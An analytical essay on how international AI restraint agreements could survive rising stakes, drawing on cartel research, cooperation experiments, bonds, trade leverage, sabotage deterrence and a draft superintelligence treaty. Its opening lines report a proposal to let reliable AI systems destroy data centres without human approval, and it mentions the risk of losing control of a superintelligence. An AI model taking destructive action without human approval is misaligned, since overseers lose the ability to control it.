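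Forethought suggests, as one remedy, letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. It would prefer to start the whole plan differently, with governments stopping compute growth and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a pause without compute growth would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. But software improvements reach hidden projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought expects AI to be harder to keep safe when it advances through better software than when it advances through more compute.

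## Evidence from cartels and high-stakes experiments

No two governments have yet kept a binding AI agreement while the stakes rose, so the closest evidence comes from other settings. Firms that fix prices have faced a similar problem many times. Price-fixing is usually illegal, so these firms cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement and must rely on the threat of a price war to deter cheating. Their stakes also rise and fall with demand.

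### Cartels in a boom

A cartel member gains most by cheating when demand is high, because there are more sales to take from the others. Rotemberg and Saloner worked out how a cartel should respond in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), and their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), gives the full model. In their model, all firms see the level of demand before they set prices, and demand in one period doesn't predict demand in the next. A boom therefore raises the temptation to cheat but doesn't change the value of future cooperation.

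For example, suppose two firms share a market where demand is equally likely to be low or high in each period. At the most profitable price, each firm earns 1 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. As in the earlier cartel example, a firm that undercuts the other gains an amount equal to its usual profit but sets off a permanent price war. At a discount factor of 0.6, the price war costs a firm 1.5 times the average profit it would otherwise have earned per period.

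| Arrangement in a boom | Profit when demand is low | Profit when demand is high | Future loss from cheating | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 1 | 4 | 3.75 | No, cheating pays in a boom |
| Partial collusion | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| No collusion | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | No, cheating pays even when demand is low |

Full collusion fails because a firm gains 4 by cheating in a boom and loses only 3.75. If the cartel lowers its boom price until each firm earns 3, the gain and the loss are both 3, which is just enough to deter cheating. A cartel that stopped colluding in booms would have so little future profit to protect that it could not collude when demand was low either. Rotemberg and Saloner found more generally that a cartel limited to the monopoly price and the competitive price colludes under fewer demand conditions than one that can choose prices in between.

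Rotemberg and Saloner looked for this pattern in American industries. From 1947 to 1981, the real price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster. When national output grew one percentage point faster, the change in the cement price was about 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points lower. The price rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958 and fell in 1955 and 1959. They acknowledged that their regressions left out other influences, such as the industry's capacity.

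An earlier study of the car industry by Timothy Bresnahan found that competitive pricing fitted the data for 1955, while collusive pricing fitted the data for 1954 and 1956. The economy shrank by 1% in 1954, grew by 7% in 1955 and grew by 2% in 1956.

The evidence is more detailed for the railway cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. The table shows an index of how far the railways departed from the cartel's terms, alongside two measures of demand. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways, so demand for rail was higher when ice closed the lakes for longer.

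| Year | Departure from cartel terms | Rail shipments (million bushels) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest shipments. Low prices could have caused the large shipments, so the lake closures are better evidence of high demand. But the closures do not explain why there was a price war in 1884 and not in 1883. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the difference to the grain harvest, which was 12% smaller in 1883. However, the smallest harvest of the period was in 1881, when there was also a price war. With only seven years of data, one can easily find an explanation for each exception.

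The timing of the wars also fits the earlier argument about expected breakdowns. Two price wars began around January, months before anyone could know exactly when the lakes would reopen. Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that traders estimated the reopening date from the thickness of the ice. A railway that expected a price war later in the year had less to lose by cutting its prices immediately.

### When firms expect demand to keep rising

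In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms are tempted to cheat in a boom because they expect it to pass. They noted that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing future profits might be enough to keep them colluding. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, developed this point with a model in which demand follows a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when a price war would cost them relatively little.

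Suppose two firms collude, each earning profits of 1, 2, 3 and 2 in a repeating cycle, with a discount factor of 0.7. A firm earning 2 gains 2 by cheating, whether demand is rising or falling. But a price war costs it 5.1 in future profits if demand is rising and only 4.2 if demand is falling. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain when demand is rising, even at the same level of demand. When the firms can't sustain full collusion, Haltiwanger and Harrington's model implies a lower price when demand is falling than when it is rising.

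Bagwell and Staiger connected the two results in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*. They found that collusive prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and may fall if it tends to reverse. The price swings are larger when firms expect booms to be short and recessions long. For AI, this means that a breakthrough that briefly makes breakout more attractive has a different effect from steady growth in the benefits of restraint.

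Petrol prices provide a good test because seasonal changes in demand are partly predictable. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied 43 American cities over 72 months. Holding current demand and costs constant, they found that retail margins were higher when firms could expect demand to rise the following month. In the 1993 version of the paper, which covered 59 cities, a 10% increase in expected demand was associated with a margin about 3.7% higher, and a 10% increase in the next month's wholesale price with one about 3.7% lower.

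This is stronger evidence than the railway case because it isolates expectations about the future. Borenstein and Shepard also found that stockpiling could not explain the results. However, they observed margins, not whether a cartel survived. The evidence supports the idea that expected future profits make collusion easier, but does not show how large a rise in temptation an agreement could withstand.

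### Results that point the other way

Broader data on American manufacturing give less support. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Prices in high-margin industries did move more strongly against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. But margins in concentrated industries were closer to the level expected without collusion than to the monopoly level, so there may have been little cooperation for a boom to disrupt.

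The predictions also change if firms must build capacity in advance. According to *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, expensive capacity can reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's result, so that at the same level of demand, prices are lower in the boom than in the recession. This matters for AI because computing power is a costly form of capacity.

The clearest contrary result comes from a laboratory experiment, *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets* (Abbink and Brandts, 2006). Pairs of subjects set prices while demand either grew at a constant rate or shrank along the same path in reverse, in a market designed to make the best collusive price obvious. Subjects colluded significantly more in the shrinking market, the opposite of what the growth condition implies. Abbink and Brandts suggest that the prospect of rapidly disappearing profits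 made subjects more disciplined.

If that explanation is right, people may treat growth as a reason to take risks, because losing an opportunity today seems minor compared with the opportunities to come. A government that expects AI to become far more valuable could make the same mistake.

### Experiments with changing stakes

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) found that rising stakes helped people cooperate in their twice-played prisoner's dilemma, described earlier. The stakes in the two rounds added up to 10. In a round with stake x, each player earned 3x if both cooperated and x if both defected, while a lone defector earned 4x and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The gain from defecting on a cooperator and the gain from mutual cooperation therefore both grew in proportion to the stake. In each of five sessions, 22 people played 20 games with a new partner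 each time, and a computer randomly chose how to split the 10 between rounds.

*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) then let players choose how to divide the stake between rounds. Each player in a pair proposed a division, and the computer used one of the two without revealing whose it was. The division with the highest joint earnings hardly changed. Based on a fitted curve for the last ten games, it had 62% of the stake in the second round when players chose and 67% when the computer did, but the difference was not significant. With practice, players moved towards the best division.

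Players also earned more when they had chosen the division themselves than when the computer had imposed the same one. In their working paper, Andreoni and colleagues suggested this may be because a sensible proposal signals that a partner understands the game and intends to cooperate. Two governments could send a similar signal by proposing a modest pacing agreement before a more demanding one. However, the players knew exactly how far the stakes would rise, and the largest stake came in a final round that most governments would try to avoid.

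Expectations matter in longer games too. *Human Behavior patterns in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chalioti and Hunmna, 2025) describes an experiment with two sets of payoffs.

| | T | C | R | S | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 52 | 32 | 24 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Game B | 82 | 62 | 24 | 10 | 0.34 |

Temptation is 20 in both games, but the value of cooperation is 8 in A and 38 in B. Players play one of the games in the first round, and a single random draw then determines which game they play in all later rounds. At a discount factor of 0.6, they can sustain cooperation in those later rounds only if they draw B. They can therefore sustain cooperation in the first round only if the chance of drawing A is at most about 65%, whichever game they play first.

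According to Chalioti and Hunmna, three earlier studies found that people were more likely to cooperate at the start when the chance of the less favourable game was below such a limit. One of them, Kloosterman's *Cooperation in stochastic games* (2019), found this effect once subjects had gained enough experience. These results support the growth condition more directly than cartel data do, because the researchers controlled what subjects could expect. But Kloosterman's subjects also kept cooperating after a draw that made cooperation impossible in equilibrium, so people may keep to an agreement longer than the backward argument implies.

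Greater temptation can weaken cooperation even when there is no next round. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, subjects played eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's choice before making their own. Few second movers returned cooperation and punished defection in all eight versions. Second movers were more likely to reciprocate in this way when they had less to gain from defecting and when defecting would hurt their partner more. Evidence that people reciprocate at one level of temptation therefore does not show that they will do so at a higher one.

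### Large sums on television

Laboratory stakes are usually small, so van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked, then privately chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that contestant took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. The study covered 574 contestants in 287 episodes, with an average jackpot of £13,416 and a maximum of £100,150. In about half of the episodes, the jackpot exceeded three months of median British earnings.

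Overall, 53% of contestants chose to split. Cooperation was highest for small jackpots and fell as the jackpot grew towards the median of £4,300, then levelled off at about 45%. In a regression that controlled for contestants' characteristics, doubling the jackpot lowered the chance that a typical contestant would split by about three percentage points.

Both temptation and the value of cooperation were half of the jackpot, so they grew together. The growth condition does not explain the decline, because the contestants had no later round. Cooperation may have declined because a wish to be fair, or to look fair on television, matters less as the money increases. Contestants also seemed to judge the jackpot against what it might have been. They split more often if a much larger jackpot had been possible, especially in early episodes, when few had seen the show and knew what a normal jackpot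 was.

Van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that contestants split because they expected the other to do so. Both split in 31% of episodes, compared with the 28% expected if their choices were independent. A contestant who faced a stealer got nothing either way, so they lost no money by splitting. In the notation used for the AI payoffs, S equals R in this game. A state that showed restraint while its rival raced could lose far more than if it had raced too, so it has a stronger reason than the contestants to care what its rival will do.

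### Loosening restraint at a peak

The cartel model suggests that two states could survive a temporary rise in temptation by relaxing restraint instead of abandoning it. Suppose that temptation and the value of cooperation are normally both 2 and that the discount factor is 0.6. Future restraint is then worth 3. If temptation doubles to 4 for one period, the states can't sustain full restraint in that period. But if temptation falls in proportion to the degree of restraint, they can keep three quarters of their usual restraint, because a state then gains only 3 by breaking out. If temptation falls with the square of restraint, as in the earlier example of restraint by degrees, they can keep about 87%.

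Suspending the agreement for that one period would be much worse. In the period before, a state would gain 2 by breaking out and lose only 1.8, the value of the restraint due to resume after the peak. Restraint would then fail in that period, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one, so the states could not cooperate until the peak had passed. If the states instead kept three quarters of their usual restraint at the peak, a state that broke out in the period before would lose 2.7, and the agreement would hold.

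When a cartel sets a lower price, a member that cheats gains less profit. Similarly, if both states are already developing AI somewhat faster, one that races gains a smaller lead. An agreement could therefore include a higher speed limit for specified circumstances, such as a breakthrough that makes a short lead unusually valuable. The higher limit works only if the lead's unusual value is temporary, and it has an obvious drawback if the same breakthrough also makes faster development more dangerous.

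It also assumes that both sides can recognise the peak. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, all firms observe demand before they act, but a government could exaggerate its rival's temptation to justify going faster. Limits and triggers agreed in advance would make this harder than a limit negotiated during the peak.

Experiments give another reason for caution about flexible limits. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied repeated games that lasted 60 seconds on average and let subjects change their choices at any moment. Cooperation fell sharply when subjects could choose any level of cooperation instead of only cooperating or defecting. Martinez-Martinez and Normann suggest that intermediate choices led to an escalation of conflict. The subjects had to find a suitable level without a treaty that specified it. A few clearly defined speed limits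 might avoid some of the problem, but the experiment did not test this.

Cooperation also fell as groups grew from two players to nine, even though the experiment held the discount factor required for cooperation constant. Relying on everyone else was riskier in larger groups. A third serious competitor in AI could weaken restraint in the same way, even if the first two competitors' payoffs stayed the same.

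### How well firms and subjects stand in for states

Cartel members, like states, cannot go to court to enforce their agreements. But courts and competition authorities do shape how cartels behave, and *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle* (Khan and Strathearn, 2018) includes an antitrust authority in its model for this reason. States may find restraint easier in one respect, because they can sign a treaty openly and admit inspectors, while a cartel has to hide its agreement from the authorities.

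However, a firm that loses a price war has legal protection from violence and from rivals seizing its property. Its owners may lose their investment, but they can usually start again elsewhere. A state that falls behind in AI might face coercion with no higher authority to protect it. Cartel studies therefore provide evidence mostly about ordinary temptation and future profits, and little about the fear of a decisive defeat.

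The small sums in experiments are a more serious limitation. As van den Assem and colleagues note, even laboratory studies with relatively large payments rarely involve more than a few hundred dollars. Studies in poorer countries have raised the stakes to several months' wages, and most found no effect of stake size on behaviour. *Golden Balls* did show an effect, but its contestants were individuals selected by producers for television. None of this evidence is enough to estimate how a government would act if its leaders thought national survival was at stake.

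Frequent repetition also makes cooperation easier to learn and protect. Petrol retailers post their prices publicly and can change them quickly. Subjects in Martinez-Martinez and Normann's experiment played 21 games in one session, and Kloosterman's results depended on experience. Two governments would have no practice games, and one might take months to discover that the other had broken the agreement. Governments may respond to expected future benefits in the same direction as petrol retailers and laboratory subjects, but the discount factors and rates of cooperation measured in those settings probably will not carry over.

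## Penalties that grow with the stakes: bonds, collateral and interdependence

States can preserve an agreement through a temporary rise in temptation by relaxing restraint. If temptation keeps rising, though, they would have to keep relaxing it until little was left. They could instead increase the penalty for a breakout, for example by posting bonds, which are assets they would lose if they broke the agreement.

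### How large the bond has to be

Suppose each state posts a bond worth Bₜ at date t. It gets the bond back at the end of the period if it has complied and loses it if it breaks out. Restraint is then worth keeping when

(T − C)aᵗ ≤ (C − R)bᵗ × db / (1 − db) + Bₜ

The bond has to cover only the part of temptation that exceeds the loss of future cooperation. In the earlier example, the discount factor is 0.6, and temptation and the value of cooperation both start at 2. Temptation grows by 50% a period and the value of cooperation by 20%.

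| Date | Temptation | Discounted future loss | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 115.3 | 31.8 | 83.5 |
| 15 | 875.8 | 79.2 | 796.6 |

At date 5, the bond is only 16% of temptation, because the loss of future cooperation is most of the deterrent. By date 15 it is 91%, and in the long run the bond has to grow by 50% a period, as fast as temptation.

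These figures assume that both states expect the bonds to keep growing. A fixed bond fails on a date that the states can work out in advance. A bond of 100, for instance, is too small at date 11, when 134.8 is needed. Both states know this, so at date 10 they have no future cooperation to protect. The bond would then have to cover the whole temptation of 115.3, so restraint fails at date 10 too. At date 9, temptation is 76.9, which the bond covers on its own, so restraint lasts through that date. A bond of 10 lasts through date 3 and a bond of 1,000 through date 15, so multiplying the bond by ten adds about six periods.

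Even so, a fixed bond prevents restraint from unravelling all the way back to date 0, which is what happened without a bond. A bond that always equals half of temptation doesn't prevent this. It is too small from date 8 on, and before then it is large enough only if the states expect future cooperation, so both states race from the start.

Imperfect detection raises the required bond further. If a state has only a 50% chance of being caught, and loses nothing if it isn't caught, the bond required at date 10 rises from 83.5 to about 199. It more than doubles because the threat of losing future cooperation is also half as effective.

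### Hostages and deposits

Economists and sociologists have analyzed such arrangements as a form of hostage exchange. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, recounts an example from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. If the prisoner has done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who can then safely let him go.

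In Raub's basic model, one player can post a hostage before another decides whether to trust them. The hostage secures cooperation if it is worth more to its giver than the gain from abusing trust, which is T − C in the notation used here. This works even if the two never meet again. Raub suggests hostages for cases where an unusually good opportunity to cheat makes the threat of future sanctions too weak, as happens from date 5 on.

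Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, comparing a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. On this view, weapons that can devastate a country but cannot destroy its strategic forces are stabilising, because neither side gains by striking first.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) applied the idea of hostages to the economics of contracts. It distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal and protect a relationship, from credible threats, which are unilateral attempts to gain an advantage. A bond that both states post is a commitment in this sense, while a plan to sabotage the other side's data centres is closer to a threat.

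*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a deposit scheme for groups with no authority above them, such as countries negotiating a climate treaty. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody has to contribute. If everyone pays, each player gets its deposit back only by contributing its agreed share. Contributing is then the best choice whatever the others do, as long as each deposit exceeds what its owner would save by free-riding.

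The institution needs little power because it only has to withhold deposits, not collect fines. Gerber and Wichardt note that it can leave each player to prove its own compliance. But the scheme does not guarantee an agreement. If the institution keeps a small fee, there are exactly two equilibria, one in which everyone pays the deposit and one in which nobody does.

A state also has to be able to afford the deposit on top of its contribution. In their 2007 working paper, Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious goal into steps, so that each player can reuse its refunded deposit for the next step. For an AI agreement, shorter review periods could similarly reduce the deposit needed. If a state gained evenly over a year of secret racing and inspectors would catch it within three months, the bond would need to cover only about a quarter of the annual gain. Shorter review periods do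 not help if three months of racing is enough to win.

### Who holds the bond

Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the World Bank could hold the bond, but China might object because the United States is the bank's largest shareholder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in detail other drawbacks of using money as a bond. They study a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but their escrow proposal is the same kind of bond.

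If the holder has to return the deposit on a set date, a state can wait until then to break its promise. Economic growth from AI could also make a deposit trivial that seems large today. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

Their most promising candidate for a bond is computing power. A state could place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. It would keep most of the benefit, so the chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke the agreement. If the state kept a constant share of its chips abroad, the bond would grow automatically with its stock. However, the value of the chips held abroad would have to keep up with the temptation to defect, which better algorithms could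 increase even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### Whether a great power would let it go

A state strong enough to benefit from a breakout might also be strong enough to take its bond back. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the bond needed at date 10 would double to 167. Patell and Guest note that a host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin, which would force the attacker to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

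Governments may refuse to accept this vulnerability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the strongest enforcement mechanisms also raise the most severe political objections, and argues that better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

A penalty is easier to impose if it takes effect by default. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under it, a participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule for AI could require whoever holds the assets to destroy or lock them unless both states renewed their approval. But a false alarm would also trigger the penalty, and a procedure for cancelling it would give a powerful state a way to escape.

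### Whether each side keeps topping it up

At date 10, a bond last increased at date 9 would be worth 50.4, below the 83.5 required. It can help to make both states top up their bonds before either chooses between restraint and racing, because a state that refuses to top up warns its rival. That state can still leave the agreement, but it loses the advantage of surprise and gets R instead of T. The two-stage scheme of Gerber and Wichardt has this property.

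Maintaining the bond may eventually cost more than cooperation is worth. Suppose tying up assets costs 5% of their value each period. By date 14, the required bond is about 518, so maintaining it costs 25.9 a period, slightly more than the 25.7 that cooperation is worth. A 5% chance per period of losing the bond by mistake would have roughly the same effect. The cost of tying up assets is a strong reason to prefer ones that remain useful to their owner, such as chips with remote access.

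### Whether the holder wants to keep it

If each state holds the other's bond, a state that breaks out loses its own but might keep its rival's. Parisi (2017) explains Williamson's advice on this problem with the story of a besieged king who must hand over one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier one, so that the enemy is less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is worth a lot to its giver and little to its holder, while collateral is usually worth about the same to both.

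A bond has to be larger if its holder can use it. If a seized bond is worth half as much to the holder as to the owner, each bond at date 10 has to be 167 instead of 83.5, because the prospect of keeping the rival's bond adds to the temptation to defect. If it is worth just as much to the holder, the gain from the rival's bond cancels the loss of one's own, and no bond is large enough. AI chips are therefore a poor bond if the rival can use them, and a much better one if it can only destroy them.

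A hostage can also be worth less to its giver than the holder thinks. *The Hostage Problem*, an essay by David Friedman, describes how John Marshal gave King Stephen of England his young son William as security for a truce in 1152. Marshal then broke the truce, reportedly saying he could make better sons, but Stephen did not hang the boy. The bond failed because the father did not value his son enough to keep the truce and the king would not carry out the threat.

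### When survival is at stake

A bond has to cover only the difference between what a state expects from breaking out and from complying, not everything the state could lose. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could be strong enough, because chips and money are worth less than a state's survival. But a breakout may endanger survival too, which reduces the gain from attempting one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma at Z = 8, a penalty of just over 0.3 removed the temptation to break out, although survival was worth 1.

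In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A Chinese bond could change this decision without being worth as much as American survival, because it would only have to deter China enough to bring the 20% below 10%.

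The objection is much stronger if a breakout would put a state beyond punishment. In the formal model that Patell and Guest use, a penalty for breaking a promise works only if it is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from dominance. Accepting a loss in advance does not help, since an aggressive state would accept it too and then wait for its chance. Both points suggest that a bond has to take effect while a breakout is still under way.

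Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where nobody is sure that AI can deliver such dominance. If a state thinks a breakout has only a 10% chance of winning complete control, the expected gain is a tenth of the prize, and a much smaller bond could deter it. As AI improves, that probability may rise along with the prize, and the required bond would then grow faster than the prize.

### Trade as collateral already in place

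The United States and China already depend on each other for goods, and losing them would hurt both. If each expected a breach of an AI agreement to end this trade, the trade would serve as a bond that neither had to hand over. Ending it would hurt the punisher too, but the threat could still be credible, because a state that expects the other to stop trading has little reason to continue. As in the stag hunt, cooperating and not cooperating are both equilibria, so the states could punish a breach by moving from the better one to the worse.

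Both governments used this dependence in 2025 and 2026. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2025, it extended the restrictions to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in the summer. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2025, the Biden administration had also issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced AI models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

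China's main leverage has been rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of these metals, which reduced supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In September 2026, the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered appropriate levels. The two countries' leaders extended their trade truce by two months.

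These episodes are evidence that losing access to chips or rare earths hurts, which is necessary for access to work as collateral. But a state also has to be confident that it will keep its access as long as it complies. Both governments have restricted trade for reasons unrelated to any AI agreement, and the United States has less reason to keep a promise about AI if China might cut off its supply over tariffs anyway. A two-month truce is also a short guarantee for an agreement meant to last years.

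Using this leverage also gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. Suppose a state would lose trade worth 10 at date 0 by breaking out, but keep it if the agreement simply expired. In the growth example, restraint lasts through date 3 if the value of trade stays constant, through date 7 if it grows by 20% a period, and only through date 2 if it shrinks by 20% a period.

It may shrink as AI becomes more important, because a government that worries about relative gains will restrict the exports that help its rival most, and a state considering a breakout would want to reduce its own dependence first. The trade the two governments are now reviving is mostly less sensitive. ABC News reported that they plan to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, mainly items such as farm products and holiday decorations. Losing such trade would be unpleasant for either country, but would probably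 do little to stop a government that expected to win lasting control of AI.

### Sabotage as a penalty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring a breakout by threatening to destroy the project behind it, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would watch each other's AI projects and use cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles to disable any that threatened to give a rival dominance. The paper also recommends building data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

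Unlike a fixed fine, this threat may become more credible as stakes grow. Suppose the attacker would lose 20 by attacking, counting the risk of retaliation. If its rival broke out successfully, the attacker would lose 2 at date 0 and 50% more each period. Through date 5, the loss from attacking exceeds the loss it would prevent, so the threat is not credible. At date 6, the loss from a breakout reaches 22.8, and the threat becomes credible.

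The penalty can also grow as fast as the temptation. If sabotage stops at least two thirds of breakouts, and a state whose breakout fails loses at least half of what it would have gained by succeeding, breaking out brings no net gain on average, however large the prize. This depends on the loss from failure growing as fast as the gain from success, which is plausible if larger prizes lead states to build more expensive projects.

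AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that governments may not be able to tell when to attack. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress can also come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. Spies who can monitor a project can often steal its secrets too, so the monitoring that deterrence requires may itself provoke a conflict.

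The article argues that a state may miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, for instance because it thinks chips meant for a national cloud service are part of a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call for ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but according to the article, governments probably could not do so accurately and in time.

Growing stakes make false alarms more likely, because a state needs less evidence to justify an attack. With the numbers above, a state at date 6 should attack only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival has broken out. At date 10, it need only be 17% sure. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a state expects to be attacked 30% of the time even when it complies, it has less to lose by breaking out.

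A bond has an advantage here because the holder can take only part of it when the evidence is weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes increasingly severe responses to signs of a violation. Inspectors would begin by asking for clarification, then investigate and demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, they could demand a temporary pause of computing clusters or impose partial penalties. They would also have to establish whether a company had broken the rules on its own or with its government's help. One clue would be whether the government had reported a violation it should have noticed.

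### What a draft treaty prescribes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these penalties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

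A country that suspects a violation notifies the accused, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An unresolved complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

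These procedures are likely to work better against smaller countries than against the two leading ones. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence services and the right to all the information the treaty's technical body collects.

Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions without the Executive Council's approval. It may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by force. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council reviews each action, and the other members agree not to retaliate against a justified one. The treaty therefore uses the threat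 of sabotage as a deterrent. The promise not to retaliate would be least reliable if the target were a nuclear power that denied the accusation.

The draft's closest equivalent to a bond is its withdrawal clause. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This penalty grows with the country's stock of chips and, unlike a fine, removes the means to race. But the assets stay in the country until it gives them up, so it might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

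The draft would also ban research into better AI algorithms and more efficient chips, to limit how fast the temptation to cheat grows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Without a research ban, a country could gain more each year by misusing the same chips, and any bond would have to grow to match.

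For states that want stronger barriers to withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention two measures that also appear in Plan A: data centres in third countries and switches that disable the other side's chips. New chips could also require regular approval from several countries to keep working, so that a state that withdrew would lose the use of them without an attack. The switches and approvals are meant to punish a breakout, but they could help one succeed if the state breaking out had a secret stock of unrestricted chips and disabled its rival's chips at the same moment.

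## Benefits of cooperation that grow with the stakes

A bond deters a breakout by putting at risk something a state already has. An agreement could also provide a cooperation dividend, a benefit that each side receives only while restraint holds. A state that broke out would then lose all future benefits as well as its rival's restraint.

### A dividend in the growth condition

Suppose each state receives a dividend D at date 0, and the dividend grows by a factor v each period. A state that breaks out keeps the current payment, because its rival has not yet noticed, but loses every later one. Restraint is worth keeping at date t when

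(T − C)aᵗ ≤ (C − R)bᵗ × db / (1 − db) + Dvᵗ × dv / (1 − dv)

In the example used so far, the discount factor is 0.6, and temptation starts at 2 and grows by 50% a period. If the dividend also grows by 50%, dv is 0.9, and the discounted value of all later payments is nine times the current payment. A dividend that starts at 2/9, or about 0.22, therefore offsets temptation at every date, even without the value of cooperation. The table compares it with a fixed dividend of 10, which is 45 times as large at the start.

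| Date | Temptation | Loss of future cooperation | Loss of fixed dividend (10) | Loss of growing dividend (from 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 115.3 | 31.8 | 15.0 | 115.3 |

With the fixed dividend, a state that breaks out at date 7 gains 34.2 and loses 33.4, so restraint fails. The growing dividend pays only 3.8 at that date, but its later payments are worth 34.2. Raising the fixed dividend to 100 only postpones the failure to date 12.

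If both states foresee the failure, the fixed dividend has no effect. A dividend deters only through later payments, whereas a state forfeits a bond in the period of the breach, which is why even a fixed bond preserved restraint for a while. If restraint will end at date 7, a breakout at date 6 forfeits no later dividends, so restraint fails at date 6 too and, by the same reasoning, at every earlier date. A growing dividend that is slightly too small has the same problem. If it starts at 0.20 instead of 0.22, restraint first fails at date 15, and states that foresee this will race from the start.

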